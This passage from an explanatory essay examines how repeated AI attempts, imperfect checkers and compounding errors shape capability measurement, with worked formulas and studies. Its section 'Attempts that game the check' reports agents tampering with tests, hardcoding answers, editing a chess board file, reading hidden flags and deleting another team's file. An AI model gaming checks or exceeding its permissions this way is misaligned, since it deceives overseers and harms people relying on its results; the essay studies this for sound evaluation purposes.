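The mathematician's case suggests that the ability premise can be repaired by judging the success of a whole procedure instead of a single attempt. If a model proves a theorem on 1% of attempts, running it 500 times with a perfect proof checker delivers a correct proof 99.3% of the time, which satisfies the success view by almost any standard. The encyclopedia also describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between "narrow" abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up, and "wide" abilities, which also depend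 on its surroundings. Two identical copies of the model have the same narrow abilities, but the copy with a proof checker has a wide ability that the other lacks.

Another of Kenny's examples shows why the checker matters. Someone drawing from a face-down pack of cards is able to draw a card that is either red or black, but is not able to draw a red one on request. Similarly, a model that needs 500 attempts can produce a set of drafts that almost certainly contains a proof, but someone still has to find the proof among them.

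### Maximum and typical performance at work

Psychologists who study work also distinguish maximum from typical performance, but they define the maximum by the conditions people work under rather than as the best of many attempts. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set out the distinction in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988). People show their maximum performance when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort. Typical performance is what they do on an ordinary day, when these conditions are absent.

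Sackett and colleagues compared maximum and typical performance in about 1,400 supermarket cashiers, roughly half of them newly hired. To measure maximum performance, they had the cashiers ring up a standard load of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. To measure typical performance, they used records of ordinary shifts from the stores' electronic tills. The correlation between test speed and everyday speed was only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones, which means that test speed accounted for about 2% and 10% of the variation in everyday speed. A store that hired the fastest cashiers in the test would often not have hired the fastest on the job.

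Sackett and colleagues argue that maximum performance mainly reflects what people can do, while typical performance also reflects how hard they choose to work. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 people who searched for information on the internet. As the theory predicts, participants' motivation rose significantly under maximum-performance conditions. When everyone is trying hard, differences in performance depend less on effort and more on knowledge and skill.

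The cashiers' results do not carry over directly to repeated attempts by a model. A cashier's two scores differ largely because of effort, while a model's attempts differ by chance even under identical conditions. A closer parallel is elicitation, the AI evaluators' term for drawing out a model's best results with better instructions, better tools or more computing time. A developer who tunes all of these before measuring pass@1 reports typical performance across single attempts, but something like what psychologists call maximum performance. Customers who use the same model with a hasty request and default settings may get a lower success rate, just as the store would see slower cashiers on an ordinary day.

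### How good the selector must be

A rare success is usable only if a checker can identify it, and rarer successes require a more accurate checker. Suppose a system succeeds on 1% of attempts and makes 500 of them, so that about 5 answers are right and 495 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones will approve about ten answers, only half of them right. If it wrongly accepts only 0.01% of bad answers, it approves 0.05 wrong ones on average, and about 99% of the answers it approves are right.

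More generally, let p be the success rate, s the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of approved answers that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The formula does not include the number of attempts. With 5,000 attempts instead of 500, the user would get about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, still with no way to tell them apart. The table shows the share of approved answers that are right when the checker accepts every right answer.

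| Success rate | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 0.01% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A checker that is excellent for one task can thus be useless for a harder one. When the false-acceptance rate f equals the success rate p, about half the approved answers are wrong. The user can mostly trust approved answers only once f falls to around a hundredth of p.

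Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones, the user needs about twice as many attempts but can still trust the result. In the example, where the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, rejecting half of the right ones lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 50% to 34%.

### Proof checkers, tests, votes and reviewers

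Real selectors differ greatly in their false-acceptance rates and in the kinds of work they can judge. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Its false-acceptance rate is practically zero, so even a one-in-a-million success rate is usable by anyone who can pay for the attempts. This is one reason AI systems have been able to settle open problems in mathematics. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express the intended theorem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call a selector without false acceptances an "oracle verifier" and note that most fields have none.

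Test suites are available for much more work, but they check a program only on the inputs they include, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on other inputs. How often that happens depends on both the tests and the programs, because a suite that catches crude errors may miss subtle ones.

A majority vote needs no checker. The system answers many times and the user takes the most common answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. With a success rate of 30% and no wrong answer given more than 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts will nearly always be right, although most individual attempts are wrong. But voting doesn't help when success is rare. If 5 of 500 answers are right and 50 share the same mistake, the vote selects the mistake. Stroebl and colleagues' survey of methods also notes that voting makes results worse on hard tasks, and adds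 that it is of little use where answers are long and varied. Two correct programs or essays are seldom identical, so there may be no repeated answer to count.

Human reviewers can judge almost any kind of work, but they are slow. At ten minutes each, 500 answers would take 83 hours to review. Reviewers are more useful after a quicker check has reduced the number of answers. In the example with 5 right and 5 wrong survivors, a reviewer could read all ten in under two hours. If the reviewer accepted every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, the share of right answers would rise from 50% to 91%. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer catches errors the tests missed as easily as any others, and wrong answers that survive one check tend to be the most plausible. If only an expert can tell which answer is right, the procedure also depends on the expertise that the system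 was supposed to exceed.

### Sampling against imperfect tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured how much an imperfect test suite limits repeated sampling. They used HumanEval, the Python problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex, and a similar set called MBPP. Both have extended versions with many more tests. They generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval problem from each of a range of models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama and Command families. They used the original tests as the selector, then ran the extended tests on the solutions that passed to see which were really correct.

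The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. This limits what sampling can achieve. With unlimited attempts, the model eventually produces a program that passes, but the user's chance of getting a correct one is only the share of passing programs that are correct. If that share is lower than a stronger model's pass@1, the weaker model can't catch up however many attempts it gets. Several of the models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. If the researchers had also used the original tests for scoring, the wrong solutions would have counted as successes and hidden this limit. Many published pass@k figures are produced this way.

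Some of the errors were ordinary. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list, and one solution also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained no decimals. Other solutions failed when given an empty list, or were too slow on large inputs. Solutions that passed only the original tests also tended to be less well written, for example by ignoring the requested naming style.

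For some models, the share of wrong answers among those accepted also grew with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent, because later attempts go mostly to the hard tasks. If 0.1% of attempts on a hard task are correct and 1% are wrong but pass the tests, the first solution to pass will be wrong ten times in eleven. Without the extra attempts, the user would have known that the task was unsolved.

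Whether to keep trying depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct solution a value of 1, no solution a value of 0, and a wrong solution that passed the tests a penalty of between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models whose results they plotted, even though they ignored the cost of computing. With a high enough penalty, the best number is zero. If the penalty is c, accepting solutions that pass the tests is worthwhile only when the share of them that is correct is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4.

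In these experiments, models from 2024 or earlier wrote short programs, which were checked with tests written by people. The result came largely from the problems with the poorest tests. With more attempts, the share of wrong answers rose steeply for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why. Better tests and better models would both raise the ceiling, but any procedure whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers will still have one, as a matter of arithmetic.

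### Attempts that game the check

The wrong solutions in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments were mostly real attempts at the problem that happened to pass the tests. An agent that can run commands, open files and search the web can also pass tests by exploiting loopholes instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often write the expected answers directly into their programs or tamper with the tests. The false-acceptance rate then depends on the agent as well as the checker, because an agent that is better at finding loopholes gets more wrong answers past the same tests.

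Inferring an ability from results alone can be badly misleading, as a chess experiment shows. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) describes how Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs. It won some of these games by editing the file that stores the board, and none by fair play. Someone who applied the ability argument to the recorded wins would conclude that o3 plays chess better than the world champion, when the wins are evidence of its ability to edit that file.

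Cheating inflates pass@k more than it inflates the other measures. If an attempt at a task succeeds honestly with probability h and passes by cheating with probability c, the measured pass@k is

1 − (1 − h − c)^k.

For a task that the system can't solve honestly at all, h is 0. If it cheats successfully on 1% of attempts, its measured pass@1 is only 1%, but its pass@100 is 63% and its pass@500 is over 99%. Pass^k stays close to zero throughout, because a cheat that rarely works is very unlikely to succeed on all k attempts.

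The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The second and third columns below are calculated from the published rates, assuming a task on which the model cheats at its average rate.

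| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 10 attempts | At least one cheat in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even the model with the lowest cheating rate in the table would be more likely than not to cheat at least once in 100 attempts at such a task. These figures are upper limits for a typical benchmark because they assume that cheating is spread evenly across tasks, just as pass@k is highest when success is spread evenly. If all of Astra's cheating happened in one scenario, it would have cheated in 20% of the runs there and in none of the runs in the other 24 scenarios, so repeated attempts could inflate its score on at most 4% of the tasks. The rates are also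 uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same average as Fable. That range implies an 11% to 56% chance of cheating at least once in ten attempts.

Gray Swan also counts violations that do not fool a checker. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This would count as cheating whether or not an automatic check accepted the result. Measuring how much cheating inflates a score requires looking at the attempts that passed.

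In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. The models passed by finding a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which is easy to check automatically but can be obtained without doing the exercise. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the flag from files belonging to the test's own software. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. For some models, cheating inflated the score as much as fivefold. Each model had only one attempt per exercise under each set of instructions, and repeated sampling could make the problem worse.

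Anti-cheating instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The strictest version, which listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the instructions.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites a figure from NIST, the American standards institute, of 0.3% of logs on one benchmark of the same kind. NIST's figure is a share of all runs, while the 37.1% is a share of successful ones, but that difference alone can't explain the gap. NIST warns that its review may have missed cases. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, says the same of its own audit, in which a language model read the full record of each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Decoder reports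 that every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect.

Cheating also undermines the assumption that attempts are independent, at least when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If a team of agents share their drafts and the user keeps the best one, a single loophole can therefore compromise most of the drafts, and the formulas for pass@k don't apply.

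An evaluator can limit the effect of false passes by reading the passing runs. A claim of peak performance needs only one genuine success per task, so the evaluator can stop at the first one and count the task as failed if there is none. This takes much less work than auditing every run.

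## When the best result decides the outcome

How much a rare success is worth depends on the activity. One correct proof settles a theorem, however many failed drafts came before it, but a bank needs almost every payment to arrive, and no single successful payment can make up for a thousand lost ones.

### Best, total and weakest-link activities

Adam Mastroianni, a psychologist who writes the newsletter Experimental History, distinguishes strong-link problems, where the outcome depends on the best results, from weak-link problems, where it depends on the worst. *A model of strong link science and peer review* illustrates the distinction with a javelin thrower, whose score is the longest throw, and a team on an obstacle course, which wins only once its weakest member has crossed the line.

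Much ordinary work belongs to neither group because its value is the sum of all the results. A translation agency earns something from every document it delivers, so the number of documents and their average quality matter, while one superb translation makes little difference.

The best result often suffices when people can keep and copy it. Once someone has found a proof or the formula of a drug, others can use it without repeating the search. If a system proves a theorem on one attempt in 10,000, the proof is still valid. Successful surgery can't be copied this way, because the next patient needs another operation.

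Circumstances can turn one kind of problem into the other. Mastroianni gives the example of a patient who learns that an illness is terminal. The patient will die with average care, and so wants the rare treatment that works, even if most experimental treatments fail. A drug company faces both kinds of problem. Thousands of candidate compounds can fail as long as one works, but every batch that leaves the factory has to be safe.

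The best-known economic model of weak-link work is in Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a mistake in any task reduces the value of the whole product, so the quality levels of the tasks multiply. If ten workers each preserve 99% of the product's possible value, the finished product has about 90% of it. If they each preserve 95%, it has about 60%.

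If a firm replaces one of the ten 99% workers with an AI system that averages 80%, the product's value falls from 90% to 73% of the maximum, however good the system's best work is. Kremer assumes that a firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity within a single production chain, so two careless workers can't replace a careful one. In his model, highly skilled workers end up working together because a careful worker adds more value when colleagues are careful too. For the same reason, the most careful teams lose the most from an unreliable member.

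*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy in which trouble at any point in a production chain can sharply reduce output, because the inputs depend on one another. But consumers can easily switch between finished goods, so GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive producers. Similarly, an AI system's failures matter less when one attempt can replace another, and more when every attempt has to work.

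Mastroianni argues that science is a strong-link problem and that, in the long run, bad work "doesn't matter at all". Both claims hold only to the extent that people can identify bad work and discard it easily. A false result can waste years of research if others build on it, and large numbers of plausible but bad papers take up reviewers' time.

### The mathematics of the maximum

Suppose that experts' attempts at a task score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, while an AI system's attempts average 80, with a standard deviation of 15. The system is much worse on a typical attempt but also much more variable. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and attempts are independent, the expected best of k attempts is

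μ + σ·m(k),

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and m(k) is the expected largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m(k) is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. By symmetry, the expected worst score is μ − σ·m(k).

| Attempts by each side | Expert's best | System's best | Expert's worst | System's worst |
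|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 108 | 103 | 92 | 57 |
| 27 | 110 | 110 | 90 | 50 |
| 100 | 113 | 118 | 87 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 116 | 129 | 84 | 31 |

The expert's expected best result is higher than the system's after ten attempts each but lower after a hundred, with the crossover near 27. If the total score counts instead, the expert leads by 25% at any equal number of attempts. The system's worst result falls further behind the expert's as attempts accumulate, because the spread that raises its best score also lowers its worst.

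A score of 110 is two standard deviations above average for both the expert and the system, so each exceeds it on about 2.3% of attempts. The expert is more likely to exceed any lower score and the system any higher one, which is why the lead in the best score changes hands. The system scores above 120 about once in 260 attempts, and the expert about once in 32,000. When only exceptional results count, a wide spread can therefore matter more than a high average.

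The two expected bests are equal when m(k) equals the gap between the averages divided by the gap between the standard deviations, which here is 20/10, or 2. Because m(k) grows slowly, the number of attempts needed to reach this point is very sensitive to the averages. If the system averaged 70 instead of 80, m(k) would have to reach 3, which takes about 440 attempts.

The table gives both sides the same number of attempts, but a system is usually easier to copy than an expert. If the expert makes ten attempts, the system needs only 20 to match the expert's expected best. A fair comparison may require an equal number of attempts, but an adversary or a competitor has no reason to keep to that limit.

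The advantage also depends on the system's best scores continuing to rise as the bell curve predicts. A bell curve has no upper limit, but a real system may have one. If the system lacks an idea needed to score above 105, its best score in a million attempts will still be below the expert's best in ten. The small models that Deng and colleagues tested on competition mathematics levelled off in this way. In other cases the bell curve fits fairly well. From the median and spread that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured in their flight-delay experiment, the formula predicts a best score of about 0.772 in 312 runs, and the best legitimate run scored 0.7695.

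### Rare successes and correlated attempts

For pass-or-fail tasks, a large number of attempts can make up for a tiny success rate. A system that succeeds on 0.1% of independent attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.995%

of succeeding at least once in 10,000. On average it would succeed ten times, and it would fail completely only about once in 22,000 such series.

This near-certainty disappears if attempts tend to fail on the same problems. All attempts by one model share its training and blind spots, so a measured rate of 0.1% may be an average over problems the model can sometimes solve and problems it can never solve. The average success rate is 0.1% in each row of the following table.

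| Share of problems within reach | Success rate on those problems | Chance of solving a randomly chosen problem in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |

A pass@1 of 0.1% is compatible with all three cases.

Attempts can also be correlated because they follow the same plan. If 10,000 agents work in groups of 100 and every agent in a group succeeds or fails with the group's plan, there are only 100 independent attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 9.5%.

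Correlation between attempts also lowers the expected best graded score. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of ρ, the expected best becomes μ + σ√(1 − ρ)·m(k). With ρ = 0.5, the system's expected best of 100 attempts falls from 118 to 107. If the expert side's attempts remained independent, it would keep its lead for more than 3,000 attempts.

Human attempts are correlated too, because experts in a field read the same papers and learn the same methods. But people usually differ more from one another than copies of a single model do. A developer can make AI attempts more varied by using several models or assigning each agent a different approach.

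Failed attempts also cost money. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. An AI system that costs $500 an attempt and succeeds 0.1% of the time therefore costs $500,000 per success. An expert who charges $50,000 an attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $250,000 per success, half as much. If the price of the system's attempts fell to $100, its cost per success would fall to $100,000, making it cheaper than the expert even though it was no more capable than before.

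### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas because proof checkers can confirm a rare success. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a smooth solution to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. This settled one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

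OpenAI found the Navier–Stokes proof by setting agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a post of the same title. The agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and a formal version that a computer could check took another 17 hours. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which listed five of the seven problems as still open a month later. The agents' failure to solve those five does not weaken the Navier–Stokes proof.

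OpenAI followed this with a much broader release on October 6, described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI classed 63% of these 372 as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore produced a result on about 9% of the problems it tried and a full solution on about 6%. Complete proofs in Lean accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

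A failure rate of more than 90% would be disastrous in customer service, but a mathematician who had to work through the same 4,000 open problems would almost certainly solve far fewer than 372. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a system is below expert level, because experts may do even worse on the same tasks.

The most striking result in the release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver. TechSpot quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that the same work by a human "would be an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

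Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with the company's internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The post reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers were resolved in six months during the wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

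Humans also make many attempts, which strengthens the case for counting AI's best results in mathematics. A problem stays open only while every human attempt at it fails. The best people in the field may have worked on a famous problem over decades, so an AI that solves it first beats the best result of a very large human effort. The argument is weaker for obscure problems that few people have seriously tried to solve. Ranking problems by mentions, as djbinder does, helps focus the count on problems that mathematicians have cared about.

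Still, both the models and the people who direct them build on earlier mathematicians' theory, and some of the 2026 results came from people working with heavy AI assistance. The count is strong evidence that AI has raised the best results available in mathematics, but it doesn't separate the models' contribution from their users'.

Most of the models' successes were general proofs or disproofs, which are much harder to reach by blind search than counterexamples are. A counterexample disproves a general statement with a single case, so a model can look for one by testing huge numbers of candidates. djbinder finds that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's release.

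### The missing count of attempts

A mathematician who wants to know how likely the model is to solve a particular problem needs its success rate, which can't be calculated from a list of solved problems alone. Ten solutions from ten problems would suggest near-perfect reliability, while ten from 500 would mean a success rate of 2%. The solutions are equally valuable to mathematics in both cases.

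People guess at the number of failures when a developer does not publish it. In early September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions it had announced. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model whose training began on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

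The advisory group, AGMAI, then asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once state how many problems of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve, and how it chose the problems. It also recommends reporting the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. OpenAI included statistics on attempted problems in its release a week later.

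The way a laboratory chooses its problems can greatly change the rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% in the October release with the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier. Without knowing how hard each set of problems was, a reader can't tell which rate to expect on a new problem. News that a problem has been solved can also influence what a laboratory chooses, because it is a reason to think the problem worth trying. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved.

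What the 9.3% measures also depends on how many attempts the model had at each of the 4,000 problems. With one attempt at each, 9.3% was its pass@1. With ten, 9.3% was its pass@10, and its pass@1 could have been anywhere from about 1% to 9.3%, depending on how many of the ten attempts succeeded on each problem it solved.

Leaving out the failures also makes each success look cheaper. OpenAI reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. If each unsolved problem cost as much, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is nearly eleven times the cost without the failures, though still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. The most important results may have cost much more than the average. The theorem about the zeta function, for example, did not come from OpenAI's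 standard procedure.

Fixing the list of problems in advance avoids much of this uncertainty. First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, gives every model the same problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch right. Models have improved a lot since then, and ten problems give only a rough estimate of a success rate, but a reader knows how many problems the model failed. djbinder's ranked list has a similar advantage, because a developer can't remove the 68 unresolved problems from it. However, the list doesn't record how many attempts the models made on any of them.

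### When failed attempts raise an alarm

Computer security combines strong-link and weak-link problems, because an attacker needs only one way into a network while the defender has to protect every entrance. An AI system that usually fails can therefore still be useful to an attacker, but a defender can lose despite doing almost everything right.

Average progress can mislead here. Suppose one system always completes half the steps of an attack, while another completes all of them in one attempt out of ten and a third of them in the rest. The first has the higher average, 50% of steps against 40%, but only the second ever completes the attack.

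Unlike a failed proof, however, a failed break-in can alert the defender. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the attack. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The table shows the result for an attacker who succeeds on 0.1% of attempts.

| Chance that a failed attempt raises the alarm | Chance of getting in before the alarm |
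|---|---|
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

Without alarms, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but would probably fail if even one failed attempt in a hundred raised an alarm. Monitoring can therefore remove much of the advantage of repeated attempts, even if it misses most of them.

That protects a particular target better than it protects everyone. An attacker with a 9% chance against each of 50 targets has a 99% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes are independent. Criminals who will accept any victim can therefore rely on rare successes, while a spy with one target can't. Defenders can reduce the attacker's overall chance by warning one another, so that an alarm at one target protects the rest. A flaw in software that they all use has the opposite effect, because one success then lets the attacker into many targets.

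### Weaknesses in cryptography

Breaking cryptography is a particularly clear case in which the best attempt matters most. The algorithms that protect internet traffic are public, so anyone can search them for mathematical weaknesses without accessing another person's computer, and attempts often go undetected. A weakness found this way can affect every system that relies on the same algorithm.

AI systems began to produce notable results here in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

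These attacks also differed in how easily others could check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up of an attack that is still too slow to carry out is harder to confirm, even with a formal proof.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings on December 5. Each company, working separately with models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had told the US government,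 which called for a faster move to those standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not say how often their models had failed before finding the weaknesses. People could respond without knowing that, because if a weakness is real, they have to replace the affected algorithm whether the model found it on the first attempt or the millionth.

Cryptographers normally judge an algorithm by how well it has withstood attack. As Anthropic and OpenAI put it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But even if 1,000 independent attempts have all failed, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit also applies only to further attempts of the same kind. Decades of failed human attacks provide much less assurance against a system that searches differently, or that can make more attempts in a month than all the experts in the field have made.

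The missing number of attempts does matter for predicting how soon others will find the same weaknesses. If a model succeeds once in every ten attempts, any laboratory with a similar model could soon repeat the discovery. If it takes millions of attempts, fewer could afford to. Two companies made such findings separately within a few months, which suggests that the findings were not a fluke, although the companies' models may have much in common and each company may have searched very widely. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, and they note that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

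## How errors add up over long tasks

Although one successful attempt out of many is enough to prove a theorem, one bad step in a long attempt can spoil everything that follows. A system that does better than experts on short tasks may therefore do worse than experts on long ones, depending on how often it makes mistakes and whether it recovers.

### A hundred steps in a row

If a system gets each step of a task right with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time.

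| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The error rate in each row is a tenth of that in the row above, so a system can manage tasks ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it means that a 100-step task usually succeeds instead of usually failing.

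The formula assumes that every step is necessary, that accuracy is the same throughout, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and above all that nobody can repair an error. The last assumption is often wrong. A programmer who mistypes a command sees an error message and types it again. If a system repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − r). A system that is 99% accurate and repairs nine errors in ten does as well as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none.

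An expert who makes more mistakes than an AI system can still do better on long tasks by correcting them. Suppose the system gets 99.5% of steps right but never notices its mistakes, while the expert gets 99% right and later catches and fixes four out of five mistakes. The system is more reliable on a single step if neither can go back and correct it, but over 100 steps, the expert succeeds 82% of the time and the system 61%.

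### How METR measures time horizons

The steps in a real task are hard to count, so researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing.

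Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related work. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, rated at eight hours, is to make a financial program run thirty times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, or a researcher's estimate for the 21 tasks without human times.

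Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a pass or a fail, and for tasks with a graded score the pass mark was set to represent human performance. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate, and at 80% it is h divided by 4^(1/β).

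A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Better recovery from errors seems to explain part of the gain. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that in 12 of 31, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had failed by repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, and most often failed by giving up too early.

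Any one model's time horizon is a rough estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend across models is more certain, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

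### The gap between 50% and 80%

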